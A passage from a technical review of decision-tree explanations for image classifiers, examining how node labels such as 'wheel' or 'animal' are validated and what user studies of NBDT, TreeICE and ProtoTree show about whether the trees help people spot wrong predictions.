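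The examples also weaken one claim made for the tree. Wang and Paschke criticise a flat model for using "vehicle body paint" and "side doors" to classify a cat, and say that the tree keeps such concepts away from animals. This is true of the lower nodes, but the root draws its candidate concepts from every class, so it still applies concepts meant for musicians to an image of a weightlifter.

The probabilities along the path can be useful even when the concepts are not. When the model misclassified a parking meter as a reel, the branch it took at the second node had a probability of 69%, and the correct-looking branch, "Structures & Vehicles", had 31%. In the three correct examples, every branch on the path had a probability of at least 98%. A user could treat an even split near the root as a warning.

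### Questioning a vision-language model one node at a time

The trees in *MYOPIA* consist of plain questions that a vision-language model answers in words, so they need no concept scores. *Decomposing Visual Classification* (Elmansoury, Mesabah and colleagues, 2025) had already tested such trees on GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Qwen-VL Max, which are now old models.

Asking for the class directly worked better than following the tree for every model on every dataset. With the tree, GPT-4o fell from 66.0% to 50.1% on German traffic signs, from 87.9% to 76.0% on CIFAR-10, and from 69.3% to 44.8% on photographs of everyday objects, where Qwen-VL fell from 71.0% to 38.8%. *MYOPIA*, from 2026, found the same pattern, but it shares authors with this study and has identical figures for GPT-4o on handwritten digits, so the two are better counted as one line of work.

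Elmansoury and colleagues also told GPT-4o the correct traffic sign and had it answer the questions on the tree's path to that sign. It answered 98.2% correctly. The test mostly checks the questions against the class names, because a model told that the sign is "20 kph speed limit" can say that it is round without using the image. The researchers still take the result as proof that the tree is sound and that the model understands it.

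Long paths make errors more likely. The traffic-sign tree is up to 16 levels deep, and at 95% accuracy per question, all 16 answers would be right only 44% of the time. The tree's structure also caused some errors. One node tested for a pedestrian before a later node tested for a pedestrian with a child, so every sign with a child was misclassified. Elmansoury and colleagues recommend shallow, wide trees that start with colour and shape. Adding the earlier questions and answers to the prompt didn't help, but adding descriptions of the classes usually did.

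*WISE* (Jiang, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) uses trees to write training material for such models. For each labelled image, a tree over concept scores finds a short set of concepts that support the class, and another tree finds concepts whose absence rules out competing classes. A template turns these into sentences, and the model learns to produce similar reasoning. Jiang and colleagues report that this improved interpretability by 37% and raised accuracy across ten datasets.

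The explanations can be no more accurate than the concept labels they are based on. Where people have not labelled the concepts, *WISE* marks a concept as present if its CLIP score multiplied by its weight for the image's true class is positive. CLIP scores between images and phrases are usually positive, so the label depends far more on the class than on the image. A model trained on this data could learn to describe what is typical of a species rather than what the image shows.

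### Choosing a robot's next action

The robot system *ConceptTree* puts a decision tree on top of a frozen ResNet-18 CNN. A vision-language model labels training images with concepts such as "bread inside microwave", a small layer learns to predict these labels, and a tree of at most seven levels chooses the robot's next action. The system uses the vision-language model only during training.

The score measures how far the robot gets through a task before its first wrong choice. With the previous step's concepts as extra input, the tree averaged 84.6% on heating bread, 95.1% on preparing a cola and 37.1% on making coffee. A sparse linear model on the same concepts scored 79.7%, 87.3% and 18.2%, but it scored higher than the tree on the easiest task, sorting fruit and snacks. A vision-language model that chose the actions directly scored lower than the tree on all four tasks.

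Correcting a concept works here as intended in a bottleneck design. In one case, the robot was about to open the microwave when it should have closed it, because "bread inside microwave" scored 0.555, below the node's threshold of 0.578. Setting the score to 1 produced the right action without retraining. But 0.555 would already count as "yes" at the ordinary cut-off of 0.5, so the network had recognised the bread, though barely. The mistake came from the node's threshold, which was chosen to separate actions.

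The concept layer also learns partly from the correct actions, and the weight of this extra loss has a large effect. On the coffee task, raising the weight from 0 to 1 lifted the best result from 44.0% to 80.4%. On the cola task, raising it from 0.05 to 0.5 lowered the result from 95.3% to 73.8%. According to the paper, too much weight can distort the concepts. This is the same trade-off that λ controls in a jointly trained bottleneck, and the gain on coffee could come from leakage as easily as from better concepts. Checking the concept scores against their labels at each weight would help to tell which.

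## Testing whether a node means what its label says

A tree can predict well even if its labels are wrong. A reviewer can test a label in five ways. The first takes the least work and needs only new photographs, while the later tests need labelled regions, edited images or retrained networks.

### Photographs of unseen classes

To test a label like "animal" on classes from outside the training set, *NBDT* describes four steps.

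1. State a hypothesis about the node, such as "animal against vehicle". It can come from WordNet or from a look at the classes on each branch.
2. Collect images of classes that the network has never seen, such as elephants.
3. Send each image through the node and note which branch it takes.
4. Work out the share of images that take the expected branch. If the share is low, start again with another hypothesis.

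Someone who tries ten hypotheses on the same images may find one that fits by luck, so they should test the best-fitting one on new images.

Wan, Dunlap and colleagues trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and tested it with classes from TinyImageNet. They compared each node with an ordinary ResNet18, which they counted as right if its predicted class belonged to the correct group. For an image of a turtle, for example, the ordinary network was right if it predicted any kind of animal.

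| Hypothesis | Unseen classes | Node | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal or vehicle | 71 | 74.8% | 66.1% |
| Placental or vertebrate | 36 | 54.9% | 45.5% |
| Carnivore or ungulate | 19 | 67.8% | 51.4% |
| Motor vehicle or craft | 9 | 77.8% | 69.3% |

The "animal or vehicle" node's accuracy of 74.8% is well above the 50% expected from chance, but it may not reflect a real distinction, because a node that sent every image to "animal" would also score well if most of the 71 classes were animals. Separate accuracy figures for animals and vehicles would settle this. For a larger network, the researchers do report results by class, and 80% to 95% of the images took the expected branch on both the animal and the vehicle side.

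The categories in the label "placental or vertebrate" overlap. Every placental mammal is a vertebrate, so an elephant belongs on both branches, and testing more photographs can't fix that. The label probably comes from the way the software uses WordNet. CIFAR-10 has four placental mammals (cat, dog, deer and horse), a bird and a frog, and the nearest shared ancestor of a bird and a frog is "vertebrate". If the node separates the mammals from the other two, "mammal or other vertebrate" would be a better label. Even so, 54.9% is only about five points above chance. The node may not generalize to new animals, or it may separate them by something else, such as fur.

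### A fairer baseline

The node's lead of 16.4 points on carnivores and ungulates is the largest in the table, but the node had an easier task. It chooses between two branches, while the ordinary network chooses among ten classes, of which probably only four (cat, dog, deer and horse) lie below this node. Random answers would be right 50% of the time for the node and 20% for the network, so the ordinary network's 51.4% is the better result relative to chance.

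Suppose the ordinary network sees a lion and gives these logits: frog 4, cat 3, dog 2, deer 1 and horse 0. It answers "frog", which counts as wrong. But its logits average 2.5 for the carnivores and 0.5 for the ungulates, so the same network would have chosen correctly at the node. An NBDT node only averages logits, so anyone can do this calculation for the ordinary network.

Those averaged logits are the right baseline for the claim that the tree supervision loss taught the network the concept. Both networks choose between the same options using the same calculation, so any remaining advantage of the tree-supervised network comes from its extra training. The comparison puts the ordinary network at a slight disadvantage, because it wasn't trained to have its logits averaged. A reviewer could therefore also test it using its highest logit among the four classes. If either version matched the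 node, the ordinary network had learned the distinction without the tree supervision loss.

The problem is smaller for animals and vehicles, because these two groups cover all ten classes, so every prediction by the ordinary network falls in one of them. The node's lead there is 8.7 points, and some of it could still come from averaging.

### Rival labels

New classes often share more with the training classes than the property in the label. The "craft" in CIFAR-10 are airplanes and ships, which usually appear against sky or water, as do most unseen craft. A node labeled "motor vehicle or craft" could therefore do well on new classes by detecting blue backgrounds.

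Wan, Dunlap and colleagues ran photographs of seashores through a tree trained on CIFAR-10, and 88% ended up in a group they describe as "vehicle with blue context", mostly at "ship". The tree had no correct answer available, since a seashore is neither an animal nor a vehicle. The result is still a sign that the tree relies on background, because the photographs contained a ship's usual background without the ship.

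Teddy bears gave a similar result. Although they are not animals, the tree sent 90% of them to "animal", and "dog" received more of them than any other class. The researchers interpreted this as generalisation to stuffed animals, but the result is at least as consistent with the node detecting furry things.

Some nodes may have no short label that fits, such as the one that groups airplane, cat and frog in the ResNet10 tree. The researchers point out that classes with similar weights don't always look alike.

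To choose between two labels, a reviewer needs images that fit only one of them. For "craft" and "blue background", these could be planes in a hangar, ships in dry dock and empty stretches of sea. If the node responds to the background, the reviewer should label it "blue background". That label makes the model look worse but is more useful, because readers can tell from it that a boat on a trailer may take the wrong branch. But this test can compare only the labels that someone has thought of.

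### Overlap with labelled regions

Network dissection, which CNN2DT used to name its nodes, searches more than a thousand labels for each filter. To decide where a filter counts as responding, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, find the cut-off that only 0.5% of its responses exceed, over all positions in all images. They then enlarge the feature map to the size of the image and mark the regions above the cut-off. For each concept, they calculate a single intersection over union (IoU) score across the BRODEN images. The filter counts as a detector for its highest-scoring concept if that score is above 0.04.

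The threshold for matching a filter to a concept is low. If a filter marks 100 pixels and a concept covers 100, an overlap of 8 pixels gives an intersection over union of 8/192, or 0.042, which passes although 92% of the marked pixels lie outside the concept. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that the threshold is not explained, and that only a small fraction of filters pass it even in ResNet, the network with the most interpretable filters.

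A low score threshold is partly justified because each filter can mark only about 0.5% of the pixels. If a concept covers 5% of them, even a filter that marks nothing else can't score more than about 0.1. Bau and colleagues also found that other thresholds left the ranking of networks unchanged, which is enough for their aim of comparing networks. But someone reading a tree needs to know whether a particular label is right, so each node should show its score beside its name.

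They also asked people to judge the labels for filters in a network trained to recognise scenes. Raters saw the 15 image patches that activated each filter most strongly. In the last convolutional layer, the raters agreed with an earlier human description for 194 of the 256 filters. For those 194, they accepted 71% of the automatic names and 91% of the human ones. So people accepted the automatic name for roughly 54% of all the filters in the layer.

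In another experiment, Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 responses, replacing each with a weighted sum of all the originals. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%, so single filters line up with named concepts far better than random mixtures do. This supports the view that the concepts are really present in the network. However, later layers could undo the rotation, so a network can be just as accurate without this alignment.

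### Mixed filters and spread-out concepts

A filter can pass the overlap test and still be a poor detector. In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) learned a weighted combination of all the filters in a layer for each BRODEN concept and compared it with the best single filter. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the combination matched or beat the best filter at marking the right region for 75.7% of concepts, and at deciding whether the concept was present for 88.1%.

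Those percentages are less surprising than they look, because a combination can always ignore every filter except one. Most of the exceptions were very small objects or concepts with few training examples. The size of the gain is better evidence, since combinations did up to four times as well as the best filter for some colours. Most types of concept needed about 50 filters to reach full accuracy at deciding whether the concept was present, while scenes needed about 15.

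A single filter can also respond to several concepts. One filter in AlexNet responds to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows, so the label "sheep" would be wrong for a node that uses it. In the first layer, about 15% of filters were the best single match for at least 20 concepts.

In many images that contained a dog, the regions marked by the best "dog" filter didn't overlap the dog at all, often because no response passed the cut-off. This may be the more important result for a tree that switches filters on and off, because images with no response above that cut-off would take the "no dog" branch. These misses never appear among the images that activate a filter most strongly, so Fong and Vedaldi recommend showing weaker examples as well.

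One explanation for mixed filters is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has filters. Suppose two filters store three concepts as directions: "wheel" as (1, 0), "face" as (0, 1) and "leaf" as (0.7, 0.7). The first filter responds to both wheels and leaves, so a node needs to test the second filter as well to tell them apart.

Sparse autoencoders are designed to recover such directions. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports valid, interpretable features across several types of model, but *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues that the features learned by current vision models often mix many meanings. In an experiment on a ResNet-18, giving more weight to the clearer features during training produced more consistent autoencoder features. "Consistent" here means that a feature's top images come mostly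 from one class, so a good wheel detector that responds to both cars and buses would score poorly.

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, compared features with human labels for birds and everyday scenes. They let up to three features stand for one concept, since "striped belly" might be split between a feature for stripes and one for bellies. These groups matched the labels better than single features did, but much worse than a linear probe trained for each concept. The features came from vision transformers, so the results may differ for CNNs.

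In tests of the scoring methods on an untrained autoencoder, a popular score for whether a feature has a single meaning hardly changed, so it is poor evidence for a label. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) presents a newer measure, applies it to networks including the convolutional network ConvNeXt, and separately tests the effect of deleting a concept.

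### How accurate automatic labels are

A label can be too narrow or too broad, and the usual check misses one of these errors. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that fires only for pets. The test images show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, so the neuron fires on the dogs and the cat.

| Label | Firing images that fit the label | Images fitting the label that make it fire | IoU |
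|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 67% | 100% | 0.67 |
| cat | 33% | 100% | 0.33 |
| pet | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| animal | 100% | 50% | 0.5 |

The first column covers only the images with the strongest responses, and there "animal" does as well as "pet". TreeICE's five images per node and the ten per filter that Townsend and colleagues used for ERIC have this weakness, because they can show that a label is too narrow but not that it is too broad.

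The researchers tested 18 ways of scoring labels by randomly removing half of a concept's labels or doubling their number. A good measure should give a lower score in both cases. Only five did so reliably, including correlation and IoU. Network dissection uses IoU, so its measure is sound even if its threshold has faults.

A separate crowd study, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), measured the correlation between a neuron's response and the presence of the labelled concept. It sampled images across the whole range of responses and tested five automatic naming methods on 100 neurons from a ResNet-50 and 100 from a vision transformer. The average correlations were between 0.12 and 0.19. A correlation of 0.19 means the label accounts for less than 4% of the variation in the neuron's response.

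Measurement error explains part of the low correlations, since the raters were wrong about 13% of the time. A yes-or-no label also can't match every change in a graded response. But these reasons probably aren't enough to explain correlations this low. The researchers point out that most of the methods use only the strongest responses. Neurons that respond to several concepts are another likely cause, because no single label would fit them. In an automatic version of the test on ResNet-50, the highest correlation for single-concept labels was 0.24, and one method that allowed several concepts per neuron reached 0.29.

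Work from 2026 has not solved this problem. *LINE* (2026) shows ResNet-50 neurons that different methods name differently. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) adds a step that checks each proposed name against the neuron's behaviour, and reports more accurate descriptions than earlier methods on ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. Anyone who names nodes automatically should at least include such a check.

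### Changing the picture

A node can pass all the tests so far even if it detects only something that accompanies the concept, or if the network doesn't use the concept. An intervention tests for both possibilities by removing or inserting the concept and measuring the node's score and the class's logit again.

| Node's score | Class logit | What the result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| changes | changes | The label fits and the network uses the concept, though perhaps through other filters |
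| changes | stays the same | The node detects the concept, but the network hardly uses it for this class |
| stays the same | changes | The network uses the concept, but the node tests something else |
| stays the same | stays the same | The result supports neither the label nor the concept's importance |

Klotz and colleagues made pairs of pictures to test this. An image generator changed one attribute of a bird, such as turning a solid breast into a spotted one, and kept the rest of the bird, its pose and the background the same. A classifier and then a person checked the results. When the breast changes from solid to spotted, the features matched to "spotted" should switch on and those matched to "solid" should switch off.

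The score subtracts the average change for the removed attribute from the average change for the added one. Suppose that in 100 pairs the "spotted" features switch on 60 times and off 10 times, an average change of 0.5, while the "solid" features switch on 10 times and off 40 times, an average change of −0.3. The score is then 0.5 − (−0.3) = 0.8.

With one type of autoencoder, longer lists of features matched the bird labels better but responded much less reliably to the edits. In everyday scenes, where the researchers removed whole objects, the autoencoders that matched the labels better showed little or no tendency to respond better. A good match with labelled images is therefore not enough to show that a node means what its label says. The bird pictures are not specific to autoencoders, so a reviewer could also run them through a bird tree and count how often the right node's output changes.

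Edits have side effects. The generator may leave traces, and in the segmentation experiments the network still recognised many scrambled cars. It helps to compare the result with a control edit, such as repainting a patch of the same size elsewhere in the picture.

### Changing the activations

Editing a picture shows whether the network uses a concept, but not whether it uses the particular filter in the node. To test the filter, a reviewer can leave the picture unchanged and set the filter to zero.

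Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, did this to find out whether selective filters matter most. They measured selectivity as

(a − b) / (a + b)

where a is a filter's average response to its favourite class and b is its average response to all the others. Averages of 9 and 1 give 0.8. In networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, removing highly selective filters did no more damage than removing unselective ones. On CIFAR-10 the correlation between selectivity and importance was even negative, at −0.43. So a filter that responds almost only to cars may contribute little to the network's accuracy.

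Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, agree with this result but argue that overall accuracy is the wrong measure. They removed a filter that responds to beds from a network that recognises 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a waterfall filter lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. A 50-point loss in one of 365 classes lowers the average by only 0.14 points.

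Zhou and colleagues' argument is convincing, and it suits trees well. Their summary figures show the worst-hit class after each filter was removed, and with 365 classes to choose from, some of the largest drops may be due to chance. A tree lets the reviewer predict which classes will suffer most. If a "bed" node leads to "bedroom" and "youth hostel", those classes should be the worst hit. Zhou and colleagues also found that a filter's IoU score was related to the damage in the worst-hit class, but less closely than its selectivity was, so a high IoU score is only a rough guide to importance.

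A small effect is harder to interpret because, as *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) warns, other filters may carry the same information. Removing several filters together reduces this problem. In the places network, removing the five most important filters for a class lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing random filters had almost no effect. Morcos and colleagues found that setting a filter to its average response did more damage than setting it to zero, so a reviewer should state which replacement value they used.

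*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes a different kind of intervention, in which Leavitt and Morcos penalised class selectivity during training. The networks performed well without it, and selectivity sometimes made them worse. An accurate network therefore may not contain filters that each fit a single label. But the bed filter can still matter in a network that has learned to rely on one.

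These experiments are directly relevant to surrogate trees. Chyung and colleagues could test whether the network uses the concepts in their tree by removing a probe's direction from the activations, running the remaining layers and checking whether the predictions change. Zhang and colleagues did something similar when they switched off the filters for each bird part. In a built-in tree, the prediction depends on the nodes by construction, so a reviewer learns more by editing the picture. An NBDT node also has no filter of its own to switch off.

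### Training again

The last test is to repeat the procedure and check whether the same node appears. Refitting a surrogate tree to the same network with a new sample of images shows whether the node depends on the sample. Retraining the network from new random weights shows whether the concept comes from the task or only from one training run.

A node needs to reappear after retraining only if the claim is about this kind of network in general, for example that it learns to tell animals from vehicles. A tree that describes one particular network can be correct even if another network uses different concepts.

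A reviewer can compare nodes from two networks by the images that reach each node's "yes" branch, but not by filter number, since filter 28 in one network has no connection with filter 28 in the other. If 40 images reach that branch at one node, 50 at the other and 36 at both, the overlap is 36 of 54 distinct images, or 0.67. For concepts spread over many filters, Fong and Vedaldi list how similar each concept's weights are to those of every other concept in the same network, then compare the lists between networks.

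Bau and colleagues retrained AlexNet three times and found about the same accuracy and a similar number of concept detectors each time. Similar totals are weaker evidence than matching nodes, because they don't show that the same concepts came back, let alone that a tree would choose them. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) similarly warns that, for sparse autoencoders, similar functional behaviour doesn't guarantee reproducible features.

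The results of an intervention can vary between training runs. Morcos and colleagues trained 200 networks of the same design on CIFAR-10, varying the random initialization and the learning rate. The five that did best on new images withstood the removal of filters better than the five that did worst. A reviewer should therefore repeat the removal test on each retrained network before making a general claim about the design.

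### One node through all five tests

Suppose a surrogate tree for photographs of vehicles and animals has a node labelled "wheel". The node tests whether one filter in the last convolutional layer is on.

The reviewer first collects 400 photographs of things the network has never had to classify. Half have wheels, such as prams and wheelbarrows, and half don't, such as tents and chairs. The filter is on for 150 of the 200 with wheels and for 50 of the 200 without, so 75% of the images take the expected branch.

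"Road" is an obvious rival label. The same photographs, sorted by background, come in four groups of 100.

| | On a road | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Wheels | 90 on | 60 on |
| No wheels | 45 on | 5 on |

The filter responds to both wheels and roads, but more to wheels. Wheels add 45 points on a road and 55 elsewhere, while a road adds 30 points when there are wheels and 40 when there aren't.

In the labelled collection, the filter marks 1,000 pixels, of which 300 fall on wheels and 300 on roads. Wheels cover 1,800 pixels and roads cover 5,600, so the IoU is 300/2,500 = 0.12 for "wheel" and 300/6,300 = 0.05 for "road". Network dissection would label the filter "wheel", although the same number of marked pixels fall on roads and "road" also passes the threshold.

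Next, the reviewer paints the wheels out of 100 photographs of cars for which the filter was on. The filter switches off in 70 of them, compared with 5 after a control edit of the same size, and the average logit for "car" falls from 8 to 6.5. Setting the filter to zero in the original photographs lowers the logit by only 0.2, while setting it and the four other filters that respond most to wheels to zero lowers the logit by 1.2. The network uses wheels to recognise cars, but mostly through filters that don't appear in the tree.

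Finally, the reviewer refits the tree 20 times on new samples and finds the same filter in 12 of the trees. A filter that responds to headlights takes its place in the other eight. The reviewer then retrains the network five times, and four of the new trees have a node whose "yes" branch overlaps with the original by more than half.

The reviewer could keep the node and label it "wheel, also responds to roads". The tests don't show that the network classified a picture as a car because this filter was on.

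## Testing whether the tree helps people

A tree can match the network closely and have accurate labels and still not help the person reading it. To test whether it helps, researchers give people a task and compare how well they do with the tree to how well they do without it or with another explanation. They mostly use four kinds of task.

- People look for mistakes. They see a prediction with its explanation and decide whether it is right, or pick the wrong prediction out of several.
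- People predict the model's output for an image, which tests whether the explanation has taught them how the model behaves.
- People classify the image themselves, with the model's answer and explanation as advice.
- People rate an explanation, or choose which of two models they would trust.

### Why preference is weaker evidence

Ratings and choices have no right answer, so a convincing explanation of a wrong prediction scores as well as a useful one. Müller and Klausing (2026), in *When more precision is worse*, showed that people may notice little of what an explanation reveals. Their 59 participants rated a simulated AI that judged whether people near railway tracks were in danger. To explain each decision, the researchers showed five other photographs that the AI supposedly treated as similar to the one it was judging. If all five had the same background as that photograph, the AI was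 relying on the background, which has nothing to do with danger.

Participants were warned in the instructions that too much similarity was a bad sign, but they still gave the AI 55.0 points out of 100 when the background stayed the same and 53.6 when it varied, not a significant difference. Only five people clearly preferred varied backgrounds, while 14 preferred identical ones. TreeICE also explains each node with five photographs, so its readers could easily approve of a node that responds to the background.

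Questionnaires can also include questions that nobody could answer just by looking at an explanation. In *Concepts from Representations* (2026), volunteers said whether they agreed that there was "a clear causal relationship between the explanation and the prediction". They could judge whether such a relationship was plausible, but not whether it existed. They also saw only correctly classified images, so the study couldn't show whether the explanations help people notice mistakes. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) advises against relying on simple satisfaction questionnaires.

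People's performance on a task is better evidence, but only if the task resembles what they will use the tree for. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, warn that artificial tasks that stand in for real use can also mislead. Predicting a model's output is one such task, since few people need to do it in practice.

### Finding the wrong prediction

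*NBDT* reports three surveys that compare the tree with saliency maps, a kind of heatmap. All three used ResNet18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. In one survey, people saw three images and had to find the one the model had misclassified. Those with the tree saw the path and its probabilities, such as "Animal (90%) → Mammal (95%)", but not the final class. The others saw saliency maps and class probabilities.

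| Explanation | Correct answers out of 600 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tree path | 237 | 39.5% |
| Saliency map | 87 | 14.5% |
| Guessing | about 200 | 33.3% |

The paper concludes that people recognise mistakes nearly three times better with the tree than with saliency maps. The two counts do differ by that much, but mostly because people did so badly with saliency maps. With the tree, they scored only about six percentage points above guessing. If all 600 responses were independent guesses, the number of correct answers would fall between about 177 and 223 in 95% of surveys, so the 237 recorded with the tree is probably a real improvement, though a small one.

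The saliency map result is harder to explain. The paper calls the task nearly impossible with these maps, but guessing should produce about 200 correct answers, not 87. Either something led people away from the wrong prediction, or the survey let them give no answer. Either way, 87 is a poor baseline for judging the tree.

The survey also put the tree at a disadvantage by hiding the last decision, between two leaves, where about 37% of the tree's errors happen. If 222 of the 600 responses involved such errors and people could only guess, they would have got 74 of them right. That would leave 163 correct answers out of 378, or 43%, for errors that the path could reveal.

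Even this improvement may have little to do with the labels, because a person could choose the image whose path had the lowest probability without reading the words "animal" and "mammal". The survey doesn't separate the effect of the labels from that of the probabilities beside them.

### Following the tree when it is wrong

Another survey used CIFAR-10 images so blurred that people classified only 163 of 600 (27.2%) correctly on their own. The paper describes this as not much better than guessing, although guessing among all ten classes would give 10%. People then saw each blurred image with two different predictions, one from the ordinary network with a saliency map and one from the tree with its path. The tree was right in 30% of the examples, the network in another 30%, and neither in the remaining 40%.

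With this help, people got 255 of 600 right, or 42.5%. They agreed with the tree in 312 responses (52%) and with the network in 167 (28%), and rejected both in 119.

*NBDT* interprets the 52% as an improvement in trust. But the two models were right equally often, so their accuracy didn't justify following the tree nearly twice as much. If the responses were spread evenly over the examples, the tree was right for 180 responses. Of the 312 responses that followed the tree, at least 132 therefore followed a wrong prediction. On this reading, the survey shows that a path of sensible words persuades people, and that they trusted the tree too much.

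The more favourable reading has some support, because 42.5% is better than the 30% that people would have scored by always following either model. Suppose those who rejected both models were right as often as people without help, or about 32 times out of 119. The other 479 responses would then include 223 correct ones, or 47%, so people would have been fairly good at choosing between the models. But they saw both explanations at once, so this can't be credited to the tree alone. Comparing how often people followed the tree when it was right and when it was wrong would settle the question, but the paper gives only the total.

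In the last survey, people chose whether to trust the "expert" with the saliency map, the one with the tree, or neither. The survey used only images on which the two models gave the same answer. Of the 374 people who chose one of the experts, 65.9% chose the one with the tree. On misclassified images, the share rose to 73.5%.

The paper counts both figures in the tree's favour, but the 73.5% is better seen as a warning. The tree's advantage over the saliency map was largest on images where both models gave the same wrong answer and neither deserved trust. The percentages also leave out everyone who said they trusted neither.

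### Predicting the network's output with TreeICE

Mutahar and Miller tested whether their tree helped people predict a bird classifier's output better than a linear explanation, which lists the concepts for each class with their weights. They collected 102 responses and dropped those that were incomplete or took less than ten minutes. This left 70 people, 35 in each group.

Each person saw three training images and then six test images, and chose among four species for each one. An answer counted as correct if it matched the network's prediction, not the true species.

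| Measure | Tree | Linear explanation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 74.7% | 62.8% | 0.02 |
| Confidence, out of 5 | 3.9 | 3.3 | 0.0001 |
| Trust, out of 5 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 0.55 |

Guessing would give 25%, so both groups did far better than chance. The difference between them was 0.7 of an image out of six. The p-value of 0.02 comes from a one-tailed test, which checks only whether the tree is better. A two-tailed test would give about 0.045, which is still significant, but only just. People also rated the tree higher for satisfaction and sufficient detail, but the differences in understanding, completeness and trust were not significant.

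The tree had this advantage even though its fidelity was lower, averaging 78.7% compared with 88.9% for the linear model. If those averages applied to the test images, someone who followed the tree perfectly would have scored 78.7%, only four points more than people achieved with it. People given the linear explanation scored 26 points below what they could have achieved by following it perfectly. The comparison is rough, because both explanations had higher fidelity with only four classes and people could also use their own judgement, but it suggests that the linear model's extra fidelity mostly didn't help the people using it.

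The tree matches the network less often, so people have no good reason to trust it more. The lack of a significant difference in trust is therefore not a failure of the tree. The rise in confidence would be a concern if it also occurred on wrong answers, but the averages don't show whether it did.

Because the network was so accurate, predicting its output was almost the same task as identifying the bird. People could do well by comparing the bird with the pictures in the tree, even if they learned nothing about how the network works. The study also hardly tested what happens when the network is wrong.

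### Comparing explanations with none at all

Mutahar and Miller had no group without explanations, so their study shows that the tree was better than the linear explanation but not that either was better than no explanation. *VisionLogic* (Geng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) included such a group in a study with 465 people. Participants saw images with the model's predictions and tried to work out its rule, then predicted its output on new images. One of the methods was ACE, which, like ACDTE, clusters image segments into concepts. The table gives the average accuracy over three sessions.

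| Classes | No explanation | Control | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 68.2% | 63.0% | 68.7% |
| Otter or beaver | 89.0% | 88.8% | 85.5% |
| Kit fox or red fox | 85.7% | 79.7% | 80.0% |

ACE's concepts made almost no difference to how well people did on huskies and wolves, and people did worse with them on the other two pairs. Geng and colleagues report that their method, which checks each concept by blurring part of the image, scored higher than ACE on all three pairs and significantly higher on the first two. A builder therefore can't assume that showing people concepts will do no harm.

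*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a similar experiment in which a control group received explanations with no useful information, to test whether explanations help merely by making people pay more attention. These explanations made people worse at predicting the classifier, which suggests that a wrong explanation is worse than none. The researchers also trained the husky and wolf classifier on biased images, so someone who relied only on knowledge of the animals would predict it badly. This avoids the problem with TreeICE's accurate bird classifier.

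### How people judged ProtoTree

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) provides the most direct evidence about whether people accept wrong predictions. It reports 19 studies, with 50 participants each, of four methods, including ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, the tree whose nodes detect learned image patches. Most studies used bird photographs, and the researchers hid the species names so that people had to rely on the explanations.

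In the agreement task, people saw a single prediction with its explanation and said how confident they were that the prediction was right. GradCAM and BagNet explain predictions with heatmaps.

| Method | Accepted right predictions | Accepted wrong predictions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 5.2 points |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 18.0 points |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 19.6 points |
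| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 3.2 points |

The difference between the two acceptance rates measures how well people tell correct predictions from wrong ones, because someone who accepts every prediction would get 100% in both columns. For ProtoTree the difference was only 3.2 points, so its explanations barely helped people recognise wrong predictions. In another version of the test, people marked the first step they disagreed with in the path. They judged 52.8% of the predictions correctly, which is not significantly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

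In the distinction task, people had to find the right prediction among four. For ProtoTree, the researchers showed the path down to the last two decisions, which people then made themselves by judging whether each patch was present in the photograph. People reached the right leaf 33.8% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. If they were equally good at both decisions, they agreed with the tree on each about 58% of the time, since 0.58 × 0.58 is 0.34. With GradCAM, people chose correctly 71.2% of the time, but the tasks aren't equally hard, because GradCAM users picked among four heatmaps rather than making the model's decisions.

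People could follow the tree structure, answering 86.5% of the questions correctly on a simple example tree, but they couldn't follow how the model matched patches. Their ratings of how similar each patch looked had almost no correlation (0.06) with the model's similarity scores. *This looks like what?* (2025), a review of prototype models, reprints an example in which ProtoTree gives scores from 0.960 to 0.993 to patches that a person may find quite different. It describes the problem as still unsolved.

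Some features of the study may have made ProtoTree look worse. The researchers used the default rectangular patches, which Xu-Darme and colleagues found often mark the wrong place. More accurate patches might have made the matches easier to see. The last two decisions may also be unusually hard, because they separate species that have followed the same path until then.

People thought highly of the methods, even though the explanations did little to help them find mistakes. They rated their own understanding at 3.8 out of 5 on average after the task, and at 3.5 once they saw their scores. They also said they would give up explanations only for a model that was 6.2 to 10.9 points more accurate, depending on the risk involved.

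### Good patches, poor matches

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, criticise Kim and colleagues for asking people to rate vague qualities on a fine-grained scale, and for testing only two prototype models on one dataset. They outlined the region that activated each prototype instead of drawing a rectangle around it, and asked people to choose one of two examples, "both" or "none". Their images showed birds, cars, and animals from the cat and dog families.

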